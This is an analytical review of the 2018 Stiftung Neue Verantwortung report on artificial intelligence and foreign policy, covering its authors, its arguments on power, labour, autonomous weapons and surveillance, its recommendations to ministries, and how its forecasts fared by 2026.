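# "Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy", the Stiftung Neue Verantwortung report of 2018

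## Where the report came from and what it argues

*Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy*, by Ben Scott, Stefan Heumann and Philippe Lorenz, is a 40-page paper on how foreign ministries should respond to artificial intelligence (AI). The Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV), a technology policy think tank in Berlin, published it on 15 January 2018. The authors expected AI to shift power between states and thought that foreign ministries had hardly begun to prepare. They advised ministries to start at once with their existing diplomatic tools and leave deeper reform for later. The report grew out of a workshop with the Foreign Office, Germany's foreign ministry, but it addresses foreign ministries in general, and none of its recommendations names the German one. The authors seem to use "our ministries" to mean those of liberal democracies at large.

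### The think tank, the authors and the workshop

SNV's founders set it up in 2008, when the financial crisis had persuaded them that government, business, academia and civil society needed to work together on large problems. It turned to technology in the mid-2010s and renamed itself interface in 2024. It said it made the change because its work outside Germany was growing and it wanted a name that an international audience could pronounce (interface, 2024). Foundations, public institutions and, to a very limited extent, businesses fund it, and it states that it takes no money from companies directly affected by the policies it works on. Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, funded the 2018 report.

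Scott and Heumann sat on SNV's management board. Heumann, a political scientist, had coordinated public affairs at the US Consulate General in Hamburg before joining SNV in 2013. Lorenz studied the effect of digital technology on the German labour market, which may be why the report treats job losses from automation as a matter for diplomats.

The workshop took place in Berlin in September 2017. The report lists 21 participants, ten of them from the organisations behind the event: four from the Foreign Office, three from Stiftung Mercator and the three authors. The other eleven included Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker of AI Now, a New York institute that studies the social effects of AI; Gregory Allen of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank; Christoph Peylo of Bosch; and Ludwig Siegele of *The Economist*. The security chapter relies on a study that Allen wrote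 with Taniel Chan, and the passage on discrimination by algorithms cites Crawford and Whittaker. The list includes no diplomats from other countries, although the authors generalise about what foreign ministries know and lack.

Scott's earlier career matters most for the argument. From 2010 to 2012 he advised US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton on innovation, in a small team that promoted an agenda called 21st Century Statecraft. LSE's *21st Century Statecraft* gives the official definition, in which new and adapted instruments complement the traditional tools of foreign policy. The 2018 report takes much the same approach to AI. Brookings' *The History of eDiplomacy at the U.S. Department of State* describes Scott as a central but "under-acknowledged" figure in this work.

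He had therefore seen a large ministry change quickly. The State Department's Office of eDiplomacy, its unit for using the Internet in diplomatic work, had a staff of about six until 2009. By March 2012, Hanson (2012), in *Revolution @State*, counted more than 150 people working full time on such tasks in 25 units at headquarters, with over 900 users at missions abroad. The later figures cover the whole department, so the comparison is inexact, but the growth is clear. The State Department was also unusually rich, and its minister wanted the change. Hanson (2012), in *Baked in and wired*, judged other foreign ministries' social media efforts mostly "dismal".

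### What the report means by AI

Scott and colleagues concede that AI means different things to different people. Their definition covers technologies that enable machine learning (software that derives its rules from data), natural language processing, and deduction using vast amounts of data and computing power. It also includes automated decision-making, whether by a robot or a program, that can take over work which previously only people could do.

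The report defines AI by what it replaces. This definition is practical for diplomats, who need to know which jobs, weapons and police powers will change more than they need to know how a neural network learns. But it is loose. The opening examples include commercial drones that the Islamic State reportedly modified to attack Iraqi tanks, and warehouse robots that cut Amazon's click-to-shipment time from 60–75 minutes to 15. The report presents the drones as early forms of AI-powered weapons, but nothing it says about them involves machine learning. A ministry that applied the definition literally would struggle to distinguish an AI portfolio from an automation portfolio.

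The report mentions machines that surpass human intelligence only in passing. One sentence describes the Singularity, the idea that non-biological intelligence will one day overtake human ability and transform civilisation, and the next returns to near-term capabilities. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the best-known book on the dangers of such machines, appears in a footnote about earlier breakthroughs in weaponry. The closest the report comes to discussing a loss of human control is a warning that malicious code could spread through the Internet in ways its designers could not contain. The report takes no position on whether states should negotiate over highly capable systems as such.

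That choice was fairly common at the time. Dickow and Jacob (2018) made the same one in *The Global Debate on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper the Berlin institute SWP published four months later. They explained that they saw no plan for implementing "strong" AI, which would be capable of conceptual thought, unlike the "weak" AI then in use, which solves particular problems.

### The argument and the lesson of the Internet

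Scott and colleagues begin by claiming that AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy. They expect states that lead in AI to gain wealth and military strength, and states that depend on foreign suppliers to lose some control over their own affairs. As evidence that governments already think this way, they cite China's national AI strategy and Vladimir Putin's remark that the country with an edge in AI "will be the ruler of the world".

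Both items are evidence that people believe AI will shift power, but they do not establish that it will. The footnote to the sentence that calls AI a general-purpose technology cites an economics paper on the clash between expectations of AI and the productivity statistics. That gap matters less to a foreign ministry than to an economist. If Beijing and Moscow invest and arm themselves in the belief that AI decides the rank of states, diplomats elsewhere have to deal with the consequences, even if the belief is exaggerated.

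The report's urgency comes from foreign ministries' slow response to the Internet. When Clinton made Internet freedom a priority in a January 2010 speech, many foreign-policy experts considered it a distraction from serious matters. Then came WikiLeaks, the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme, the Arab Spring and the Gezi Park protests in Turkey. Embassies had predicted little of this, and ministries had few structures for dealing with it. By 2018 most major capitals had a cyber unit in the foreign ministry, but the authors found the results mixed and wanted to avoid the same delay with AI. Siegele, the workshop guest from *The Economist*, opened a 2018 article in Internationale Politik with the same speech and the same lesson, so the comparison was evidently familiar to some of the people around the report.

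The report is broadly right that the Internet was late to become a subject of foreign policy, something to argue about with China or spend grants on. The State Department did set up a taskforce on eDiplomacy in 2002, and its *Office of eDiplomacy* page says the permanent office was founded in 2003, seven years before Clinton's speech. But that office was created to help American diplomats share knowledge with each other, after inquiries had found the department's internal communications inadequate. The department had also been slow to respond to the telegraph, waiting a dozen years after the first Morse network to hire a communications clerk.

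The harm done by the delay is harder to judge. Scott and colleagues list events that took ministries by surprise, but they name no decision that would have gone better with an earlier start. The American figures could even be read as showing that a ministry that starts late can catch up within about three years once its leadership cares. The report's conclusion follows only if a late start on AI is harder to recover from than a late start on the Internet was. Scott and colleagues believe it is, writing that the pace of AI is too fast for fixed procedures and that ministries "cannot afford to spend a decade thinking about it". But here their argument depends on a difference between the two technologies rather than on their likeness.

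### How far the analogy holds

AI in 2018 looked much like the Internet in 2008 as an organisational problem for foreign ministries. Private companies were building AI and understood it far better than any ministry did. It affected trade, security and human rights, which ministries handle in separate departments, and few career diplomats could follow the technical discussion.

AI also threatened to expose the same contradictions in US policy as the Internet had. The State Department spent close to $100 million on Internet freedom between 2008 and 2012, much of it on tools for evading censorship and surveillance. Over the same years, as Hanson recounts, American companies sold surveillance equipment to buyers from dozens of countries, and the US government carried out cyberattacks on Iran while publicly condemning such attacks. Edward Snowden's disclosures of mass surveillance by Western intelligence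 agencies added to the embarrassment in 2013. Scott and colleagues expect AI to sharpen this conflict because it makes surveillance cheaper and more precise, and the comparison with the Internet is a good one here.

The Internet is a poor precedent for how AI may distribute power. Alec Ross, Clinton's senior adviser for innovation and a colleague of Scott's, said in 2011 that connection technologies weaken governments and other big organisations and strengthen individuals and small groups. The report predicts that AI will largely do the reverse, concentrating markets, talent and data in a few companies and countries, chiefly American and Chinese, with the exception of cheap autonomous weapons in the hands of terrorists. Much of Internet diplomacy under Clinton consisted of reaching foreign publics directly, and by 2012 the State Department had an audience approaching 15 million on Facebook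 and Twitter. That skill is of limited use against the few firms and governments that hold AI technology and have little reason to share it.

The aims differ too. Washington wanted the Internet to spread to more places with fewer restrictions, and Ross could describe the conflict of the century as one between open and closed. On AI, the report argues that ministries should encourage growth and development but also set limits on weapons and surveillance. For weapons it uses a different precedent, arms control during and after the Cold War. The Internet analogy is therefore much more useful as advice on how to run a ministry than on what the ministry should seek from other states.

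### Was AI absent from the agenda?

In the executive summary, the authors call it "striking that AI is almost absent from the foreign policy agenda", but the report itself contains evidence against this. In a footnote, they mention that experts had been meeting at the UN on AI weapons for a few years. These talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, and negotiations between governments under a UN treaty are foreign policy. The authors also recommend intensifying "nascent" arms-control efforts, which implies that some already existed.

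Dickow and Jacob found further activity in May 2018. The European Commission was working on legal and ethical guidelines, the International Telecommunication Union was paying more attention to AI, and the Foreign Office was building a data-analysis system to help it detect crises early. Some of this was only weeks old, so a report from January could not have covered it. They attributed the lack of a unified German approach to the fact that responsibility was split among the Chancellery and the ministries for research, justice, labour, the interior, economics and foreign affairs. They wanted a coordinating group in the Chancellery, which is a different remedy from new expertise inside the Foreign Office.

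A narrower version of the claim is easier to defend: diplomats had taken up autonomous weapons as a separate arms control issue, but AI as a subject linking trade, security and human rights had no settled place in their work. The report's conclusion is closer to this version, since its main criticism is that research and commentary on AI and diplomacy are scarce. Even so, the report presents no survey of ministries, and its claim rests on expert impression. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy*, the page of a follow-up project with the same title, later put the claim more carefully, stating that AI had not yet been addressed as a "central challenge" for foreign policy.

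### Aggressive or pragmatic

The authors conclude that ministries should begin immediately, and they describe a range of possible reforms from "aggressive" to "pragmatic". The aggressive course would change whom ministries hire, how they train and promote people, and what it means to work as a diplomat. The authors believe this will be necessary in the decades ahead, but they recommend the pragmatic course, which applies the existing toolbox of diplomacy to AI, because asking more of most ministries "would likely be futile in the short term".

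Choosing incremental reform is realistic, but it fits poorly with the history that is supposed to support it. The authors write that ministries responded to the Internet with pragmatic, incremental reforms, and that the results rarely matched the scale of change in society. They now recommend incremental reform again, but started earlier and pursued with more ambition. They use the term broadly, since they think a small AI office or a special envoy would not be enough and technical knowledge has to spread through the whole institution.

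The State Department's experience also suggests that adopting new methods depended on political backing as well as the available tools. Clinton brought in outsiders such as Ross and protected them when they made mistakes. Where nobody gave such support, as in consular affairs and policy planning, the new methods made less progress. The report's four lessons from the Internet years cover organisation, partners, working methods and staff, but not political backing from the top. The report also tells planners to keep structural reform in mind for the "medium term", but it sets no date and offers no test for when a ministry should begin.

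## How the report expected AI to change power between states

Scott and colleagues limited the report to the world economy, international security, and democracy and human rights because foreign ministries already worked on all three. In each area, they reason from a trend in AI to problems that diplomats would have to handle, such as migration, war or a dispute with a foreign company. Their evidence is mostly press reports, consultancy estimates and forecasts from 2016 and 2017. Three of their factual claims are wrong.

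### Markets, talent and data

The economic argument starts from winner-take-all markets, in which the leading company's advantage grows until rivals can no longer catch up. The report expected AI to develop much as online platforms had. A breakthrough by an already dominant company could lock in a worldwide monopoly, and AI could also determine which companies won newer markets such as driverless cars and financial services. The report does not explain at length what would keep competitors out, but one of its remedies is open standards for data, so the authors presumably thought it was largely data.

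According to the report, the United States and China had a "considerable head start" in AI. It cited a McKinsey estimate that the leading technology companies spent $20–30 billion on AI in 2016. The report was referring to five American firms (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent). Venture capitalists invested another $5 billion in AI start-ups that year, with more than 60 per cent going to American companies. The big firms were also hiring researchers away from other countries and buying start-ups.

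A state with no such company would depend on foreign AI for its economy and perhaps its defence, while having little control over the results. The report expected more disputes with foreign firms over data protection, tax and law enforcement. Its main example was Europe, which did not make the most advanced AI hardware and software for industry and already relied on the same foreign companies for cloud computing. The report warned that this round of technology "may be the last chance to join the top ranks of global players". It also acknowledged that European governments could use talk of sovereignty to make room for their own industry.

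"Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy" is more hopeful about poorer countries in one passage. It suggests that AI might let them skip whole stages of development, as mobile phones had, because AI tools had low capital costs. But if AI is cheap to develop, it is hard to see why a handful of countries should dominate it, as the rest of the chapter expects. The two claims are compatible only if using AI is cheap and building the best systems is expensive, a distinction the report never makes.

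The report says that China expected 400 billion yuan ($59 billion) of AI-based economic activity by 2030, but the Chinese government plan of July 2017, which it cites in translation, sets that sum for 2025. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan expects the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, when related industries are to exceed 10 trillion. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) gave the same dates six months before the SNV report came out, although Siegele's 2018 article has a figure similar to the report's. China's target for 2030 was therefore two and a half times the report's figure, or 25 times if "AI-based" activity includes the related industries.

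*Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy* also describes South Korea's programme as an annual investment of $863 million over five years. According to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*, the government planned to spend 1 trillion won over the whole five years, or about $170 million a year. The lower figure strengthens the report's argument that companies far outspent governments. The Chinese figure did not belong in that comparison, because it is a target for the size of an industry, while the Korean figure is public spending.

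### From automation to unrest

The report said AI's most disruptive effects might come in the labour market. Robots and software would first replace low-skilled and semi-skilled workers. Owners of capital would collect most of the productivity gains, and the value of nearly all other work would fall. In rich countries, this would strain welfare systems that depend on taxing wages. Inequality would strengthen populist and nationalist movements, and with them opposition to immigration.

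Poorer countries had more to lose, because factory work had been their usual way out of poverty. If machines took over that work, millions of people might crowd into badly paid service jobs. Unrest would follow as living standards stopped rising, and more people would try to emigrate just as rich countries became less willing to admit them. The report compares automation with the relocation of factories to low-wage countries in the 1990s and suggests that automation could eventually have much larger effects.

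Each step is plausible, but the conclusion depends on all of them. A government could shift taxes from wages to capital, for instance, and the report concedes that growth may cushion the change in some countries. Much of the literature behind the chapter estimates how many jobs machines could do, not how many people will lose work. The forecast includes no date or numbers. The report also notes that there were no international standards for measuring automation's effect on employment, so even a correct forecast would have been difficult to confirm.

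### Cheap weapons, terrorists and data warfare

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. "Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy" treated such weapons as its most urgent subject. It said that AI might give the strongest militaries a lasting advantage, but that there was "a strong chance" others would soon catch up. AI weapons are cheaper and easier to make than missiles, nuclear bombs or aircraft carriers, and much of what a weaponised drone needs is already in civilian products.

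According to the report, AI could give authoritarian states a strong deterrent at low cost and let a weak state overturn its neighbour's long-standing superiority. Wars would become more frequent because attackers would risk less money and fewer of their own soldiers. Because machines process information faster than people do, a government willing to let them make lethal decisions would have an edge over one that was not. At that speed, existing ways of calming a crisis might stop working. Arms control would also become harder, because a dangerous AI system may look like ordinary civilian code, leaving inspectors little to search for.

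According to the report, "perhaps the greatest threat" comes from terrorists, since even unsophisticated groups could afford these weapons. Its example is an AI-guided drone carrying chemicals. AI guidance might help a group deliver a chemical weapon, but the group would still have to make or steal the chemical agent.

The report describes cyberattack programs that constantly probe networks, stockpile undiscovered software flaws and choose the best form of attack by themselves. AI systems would also be targets. They can be attacked with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a machine-learning system, such as a doctored stop sign that a self-driving car reads as a different sign. According to the report, there was no effective defence against these and little hope of one. Its discussion of disinformation starts with the alleged Russian operation during the 2016 US election,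 which used targeted advertising and automated accounts, and predicts that forged recordings and images will follow.

### What US policy requires of human operators

The report raises the concern that liberal states would put themselves at a disadvantage by insisting that humans make life-and-death decisions. It claims that "such is the law in the US", citing Defense Department Directive 3000.09 of November 2012. The directive is an internal policy, not a law, and it does not require humans to make those decisions.

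The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced the 2012 text, which the report used, in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", wording that Human Rights Watch (2023) noted was unchanged from 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that human judgment here means deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. The policy does not require anyone to steer the weapon or approve each target, and it does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

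Under the directive, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before the military fields them. Some systems are exempt, including supervised ones that protect bases and ships from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic adds that the directive binds only the Defense Department, so it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

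Congress may yet turn some of this into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would codify the review process, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. In October the Center for American Progress, which published *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still pressing for strong limits in the final bill.

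The mistake affects the argument, because "Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy" describes a liberal power that had restricted itself and might regret it. In fact the United States had not ruled out autonomous weapons, and officials have said that it may have to build them if its competitors do. A foreign ministry that wanted an international limit on these weapons would therefore have had to persuade the United States as well as China and Russia.

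### Surveillance and biased algorithms

The main worry in the chapter on democracy was that China would show other authoritarian governments how to control people with AI. China had more than 700 million Internet users, whose data companies could use to train AI. The start-up Megvii trained its facial recognition on scans from a police ministry database covering 1.3 billion citizens. Another start-up, Yitu, won a face-recognition contest that an American intelligence research agency organised. The report expected police forces elsewhere to want such tools, and noted that AI already helped censors find and delete unwanted posts.

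The Chinese plan contains better evidence for this worry than the passages the report quotes. It recommends AI for "maintaining social stability" and for promptly detecting changes in the psychology of groups. It also lists privacy violations and changes in employment among the risks of AI, and sets dates for ethical norms and laws, so Beijing was not indifferent to the harms. But a government that wants to monitor its population's mood has an obvious use for the systems the report warned about.

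The report treats surveillance as a problem in democracies as well as in China. Security agencies in democracies would want the new tools too, which would intensify what it calls the "Snowden contradictions", the clash between Internet freedom policy and Western surveillance. Its example is Mexico, where the government had used Israeli-made malware against journalists. Such spyware does not need AI, but the case shows that companies in democracies also sell tools of repression.

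"Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy" discusses discrimination by algorithm more briefly and in more general terms. A system trained on incomplete or prejudiced data will repeat the prejudice when it assesses borrowers, job applicants or neighbourhoods for police patrols. The paper treats this as a foreign-policy matter because countries would export such products before anyone had tested their social effects. It gives no example of an exported system that discriminated, and this is the least developed part of its diagnosis. The concern did spread through government. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 applies AI principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, one of which is to minimise unintended bias.

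### The missing chips

The report mentions computing power only in its definition of AI, and it never mentions chips. It treats data and talent as the scarce inputs and discusses export controls only in connection with AI weapons.

The largest gap in the report's diagnosis concerns computing hardware. Training the most capable models now takes huge data centres full of specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them using machines from the Dutch company ASML. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and has revised the rules several times since. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023, after American diplomats pressed them to.

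The Chinese plan offered a clue, since it names "high-end chips" among the things in which China lagged behind developed countries. The omission is more understandable in a text from January 2018, when the largest models were tiny by present standards. By the mid-2020s, Beijing was clearly taking the problem seriously. An "Artificial Intelligence+" policy from China's State Council, covering 2025 to 2035, calls for a larger supply of computing power alongside data and talent. A January 2026 plan for AI in manufacturing makes computing power a key priority (Ma, 2026). Xinhua's *China aims for secure, reliable supply of AI core tech by 2027* (2026) describes the same plan, and the goal in its title suggests that the government expects others to try to cut off its supply.

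Parts of the report's argument change once chips are considered. Officials can count chips and stop them at a border, which they cannot do with code. One state can therefore directly slow down another's AI industry, a form of power the report does not discuss. Europe has more leverage than the report expected, because ASML's chipmaking machines are hard to replace. Open data standards look less promising as a remedy for monopoly if the main obstacle for a newcomer is the price of computing. The low capital costs that the report expected to help poorer countries turned out to apply to using AI, while building leading models became too expensive for most states.

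### What had come true by late 2026

The report's forecast about countries has held up well. American companies build the strongest models, and Chinese companies are their closest competitors. Governments have also become far more ambitious. Xinhua's *Beijing targets trillion-yuan AI industry within two years under new action plan* (2026) reports that the capital alone is aiming for a core AI industry of more than 1 trillion yuan, which was the 2017 plan's target for the whole country by 2030. South Korea's government has pledged 150 trillion won of AI investment, according to OpenAI (2025), which is 150 times the programme cited in the 2018 report. The two Korean figures may not cover the same kinds of spending, but that could not explain most of the gap.

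The report's forecast about companies was less accurate. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Only Google belongs to a corporate group on the report's list of giants. The other three are newer companies, so the old leaders did not shut out all newcomers, although OpenAI and Anthropic grew with money and computing power from Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

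The report expected governments to struggle with foreign AI companies, but in 2026 one of these contracts led to a conflict between the US government and an American company, Anthropic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and argued that current AI was too unreliable for the second. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary then moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. By 8 April a district court had provisionally sided with the company, and an appeals court had denied its request for a stay.

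A private company had set a limit on weapons where US policy had not, which supports the report's view that AI firms would hold unusual power. The government's reaction shows that this power is limited at home, but a smaller country that depends on a foreign supplier could not retaliate in the same way. The dispute also supports the warning about the Snowden contradictions, since the argument over AI surveillance took place inside a democracy.

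Military competition has grown as *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy* predicted. In October 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reported on an order to speed up American defences against drones. Two months later, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on a new command for autonomous warfare. However, much of this activity concerns drones in general. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service described lethal autonomous weapons as not yet in widespread development, and the Pentagon had not confirmed whether it was building any.

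### Failed and undecided forecasts

The report expected AI to replace mainly low-skilled and semi-skilled labour, but it seems to have been wrong about which work AI would affect first. The models of the 2020s are best at writing, programming and analysis, which are the tasks of educated office workers, while robots that can do varied manual work have advanced more slowly. If large job losses come, they may therefore begin in rich countries with many office jobs, which would weaken the link between job losses and migration from the Global South.

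It is not yet known whether AI will cause mass unemployment. The economic gains were also still partly projections in 2025, when OpenAI cited a Bank of Korea estimate that AI could raise South Korea's GDP by up to 12.6 per cent. Even if employment falls sharply, it will take years to establish whether the job losses lead to unrest and emigration, because wars, trade disputes and interest rates also affect these outcomes.

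It is also too early to say whether cheap weapons will end the top militaries' lead. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee admits that adversaries and new technology "expose the shortcomings of our defenses", and it complains of thin munitions stocks and slow procurement. But it also credits American forces and their "exquisite systems" with continued tactical excellence in the operations of 2026. To address these problems, the committee would spend about $92 billion more than the administration requested, on priorities that include drones, counter-drone technology, munitions and shipbuilding. The 2018 report pointed out that AI weapons are cheap for weak states, but rich states can buy far more of them.

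The forecast about terrorists is difficult to test because a drone steered by a person can do much of the same damage as one that steers itself. The effect of exported surveillance is even harder to measure. Chinese companies have sold cameras and facial recognition to many governments, including democratic ones, but a sale does not show how the police use the equipment. Many of the buyers were already repressive, so blaming AI for their conduct would require knowing what they would have done without it.

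## What the report told foreign ministries to do

Scott and colleagues expected markets to move faster than policy, so they gave diplomats the fairly modest job of noticing the effects of AI early, limiting the damage and agreeing on rules with other states. Their advice covers how a ministry should organise this work and what it should try to achieve.

### Four lessons from the Internet years

Some ministries had dealt with the Internet by giving everything "cyber" to a small office. "Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy" said that economic, security and human rights departments would each need their own people who understood AI, although a central team could coordinate them. It also recommended that ministries work faster, test different approaches to a problem and accept more risk.

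A second lesson was that the ministry should be a hub in a network of companies, research institutes, civil society groups, media and other government departments. A ministry working alone would learn slowly and repeat other people's mistakes. "Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy" took as its model the partnerships with technology firms and human rights groups that had promoted Internet freedom.

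Ministries also had to keep revising their work, because bureaucracies tend to turn one answer into a permanent procedure. For this the authors proposed a planning cycle of five steps, similar to the way software companies develop products:

1. Acquire knowledge.
2. Define the problem and set priorities.
3. Develop and test competing proposals.
4. Run pilot projects.
5. Draw lessons, which feed into a new round.

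The cycle suits some diplomatic work better than other work. A ministry can cancel a grant or change an embassy's instructions after a year. But a red line or a treaty is useful because other states expect it to last, and a government that redrew its red lines every year would not be believed. "Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy" recommends both kinds of work and does not discuss the difference.

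The last lesson was that ministries would find it hard to attract, train, keep and promote people who could follow AI research and the AI market, and that the best candidates might not come through the usual route into the diplomatic service. The advice on organisation depends on solving this problem, because a ministry with only five such people cannot spread them across twenty departments and also have a coordinating team. Scott and colleagues describe technology companies paying high salaries for AI specialists but do not suggest how a ministry could compete.

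### Seven tools

The toolbox consists of instruments most large ministries already have. For information gathering and analysis, embassies would report on AI markets and government programmes, meet the people in charge and flag threats and opportunities. Ministries could also try using machine learning to sort embassy reports and find patterns in them. In policy making, ministries would use this information to set government positions, including red lines, and to make decisions about staff and money.

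Foreign ministries were to use public diplomacy to make foreign publics aware of what AI means for international relations, starting with the countries where change was likely to come soon and have large effects. Through bilateral and multilateral engagement, they were to compare experiences with like-minded allies and gradually align policy, as governments had done on cybersecurity. Their work on convening and partnerships was to bring together people from different regions and sectors, which would also improve the host's reputation.

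Grants would help civil society groups around the world learn enough about AI to take part in the debate. The last tool was to work through international and treaty organisations, starting with expert groups and low-level meetings that might eventually lead to norms or binding law.

The list contains no means of coercion. Export controls, which the United States has since applied to chips, appear only within the arms-control proposal, and sanctions are mentioned only in passing.

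### Eleven proposals

"Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy" ends each of its three thematic chapters with a short policy agenda. It names a tool for some proposals. For the others, the table gives the tool that best fits the proposal's description.

| Area | Proposal | What the ministry would do | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | Labour market assessment | Help set international standards for measuring automation's effect on jobs, and combine national figures | International organisations; grant-making |
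| Economics | Economic instability risk assessment | Build risk profiles of countries where automation could cause economic turbulence, migration or unrest | Information gathering and analysis |
| Economics | Foreign acquisition of domestic AI technology | Help decide when to restrict foreign purchases of AI firms and intellectual property | Policy making |
| Economics | Global data policy framework | Promote open data standards to limit the concentration of economic power | International organisations |
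| Security | Red lines | State which uses of AI would violate international law and human rights | Policy making |
| Security | Public diplomacy on AI ethics | Raise awareness of the ethics of autonomous killing and build shared norms | Public diplomacy |
| Security | Adapting arms control | Work for a new multilateral regime with export controls, dual-use criteria and enforcement, and ask developers to build in safeguards | Treaty organisations; partnerships |
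| Security | Combating disinformation | Lead talks on standards of trustworthy communication and share knowledge of AI tools for deception | Multilateral engagement |
| Democracy | Grants for AI and human rights | Fund research organisations that audit AI products and measure their effects | Grant-making |
| Democracy | Public diplomacy | Explain the benefits and risks of AI, and set domestic products apart as ethical | Public diplomacy |
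| Democracy | Rights-based data policy | Raise discrimination by AI in trade negotiations and economic talks | Bilateral and multilateral engagement |

Scott and colleagues ask governments to draw red lines but hardly suggest where. They mention limits on offensive capabilities and write that automated killing machines cross "clear ethical red lines". They also cite a 2015 open letter, signed by more than three thousand AI researchers, that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. They do not explicitly endorse that ban, so a ministry would have to write its own position.

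Some of the proposals also work against each other. Public diplomacy is supposed to warn people about the risks of AI and also make domestic AI products look better than foreign ones. Foreign audiences may well distrust warnings from a government that is promoting its own country's products. The report says that foreign ministries will not design the limits on surveillance by security agencies, but that diplomats should explain those limits abroad and keep their moral credibility. If the limits are weak, diplomats can do little about it. The report says a common strategic plan must reconcile security and liberty, but it does not outline one.

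### One proposal taken through the cycle

The report does not show how the five steps apply to any of its proposals. The risk profiles for economic instability are a useful test because the report states the profiles' purpose and calls for embassies to monitor AI technologies and markets. In the example below, the country, division of labour, indicators and time limits are illustrative.

Suppose a European ministry is worried about Bangladesh, where garment factories employ millions of people. To acquire knowledge, the embassy in Dhaka asks factory owners, unions and machinery suppliers how much of the work they expect to automate, while economists at headquarters collect employment figures. The policy planning staff then defines the problem by comparing Bangladesh with other exporting countries on the share of workers in garment factories, the strength of the welfare system and existing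 migration routes. It puts Bangladesh on a list of five countries to watch.

Next, departments put forward competing proposals. The development department wants to pay for retraining, the trade department wants to open the European market to other Bangladeshi goods, and the migration unit wants only a contingency plan. Outside economists test each proposal against what happened after earlier factory closures. As a pilot, the embassy funds a small retraining course in one district and pays a local institute to track layoffs there for a year. Finally, the planning staff compares the results with the risk profile, drops the indicators that failed and sends the embassy new questions.

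A one-year pilot could show whether the embassy can collect the data, but not whether mass unemployment is coming. The ministry would also struggle to distinguish jobs lost to machines from jobs lost to cancelled orders. The labour market assessment, another proposal, is supposed to provide standards for this, so the risk profiles partly depend on it.

The revision step would probably have been valuable, because a ministry that started with factory robots in 2018 would have needed to add office work, such as call centres, by the mid-2020s. Its embassies might have continued to report only on robots if the procedure had been fixed.

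### What the plan leaves open

Scott and colleagues write that adapting the existing tools well is enough for now, and probably enough "even to achieve a leadership role". But the deeper reform they postpone consists largely of new ways to hire, train and promote staff, and in their fourth lesson they recommend much the same changes now. Adapting the existing tools may therefore work only in a ministry that has already begun the deeper reform.

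The report also tells ministries to give up work on issues of declining relevance. It calls conversations about what to drop difficult but essential, yet gives no example. Any example would have annoyed somebody, and the right choice differs between countries, but the report could have offered a test for choosing. Without one, AI will probably become an extra task for people who are already busy.

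The plan includes no budget, staffing figure or measure of success. It indicates some priorities within each area. For example, economic work should start with data gathering, and arms control is the top priority in security. But it does not rank the eleven proposals, and a small ministry could not pursue them all. These gaps are more understandable because the report describes its toolbox as a skeleton for others to build on, and a staffing figure that suited the US State Department would be useless to Estonia's foreign ministry.

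That defence does not apply to the missing measure of success. The planning cycle needs one because ministries cannot draw lessons from a pilot project without knowing what result they wanted. The report could easily have suggested some measures, such as a formal mandate to negotiate on autonomous weapons, or the number of important developments that embassies reported before the press did.

### Arms control from 2018 to 2026

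The arms-control proposal has so far made little progress toward a negotiating mandate. The UN expert group on these weapons works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 as a framework to which they could add protocols. The most recent protocol dates from 2003 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

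Scott and colleagues were right to expect a "long road" and to think short-term agreements unlikely. In 2019 the CCW members adopted eleven nonbinding guiding principles, which affirmed that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use. A review conference in 2021 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, then passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and another a year later. The second, which appeared in German as *Letale autonome Waffensysteme* (2024), affirms that the UN Charter, humanitarian law, human rights law and international criminal law all apply to these weapons.

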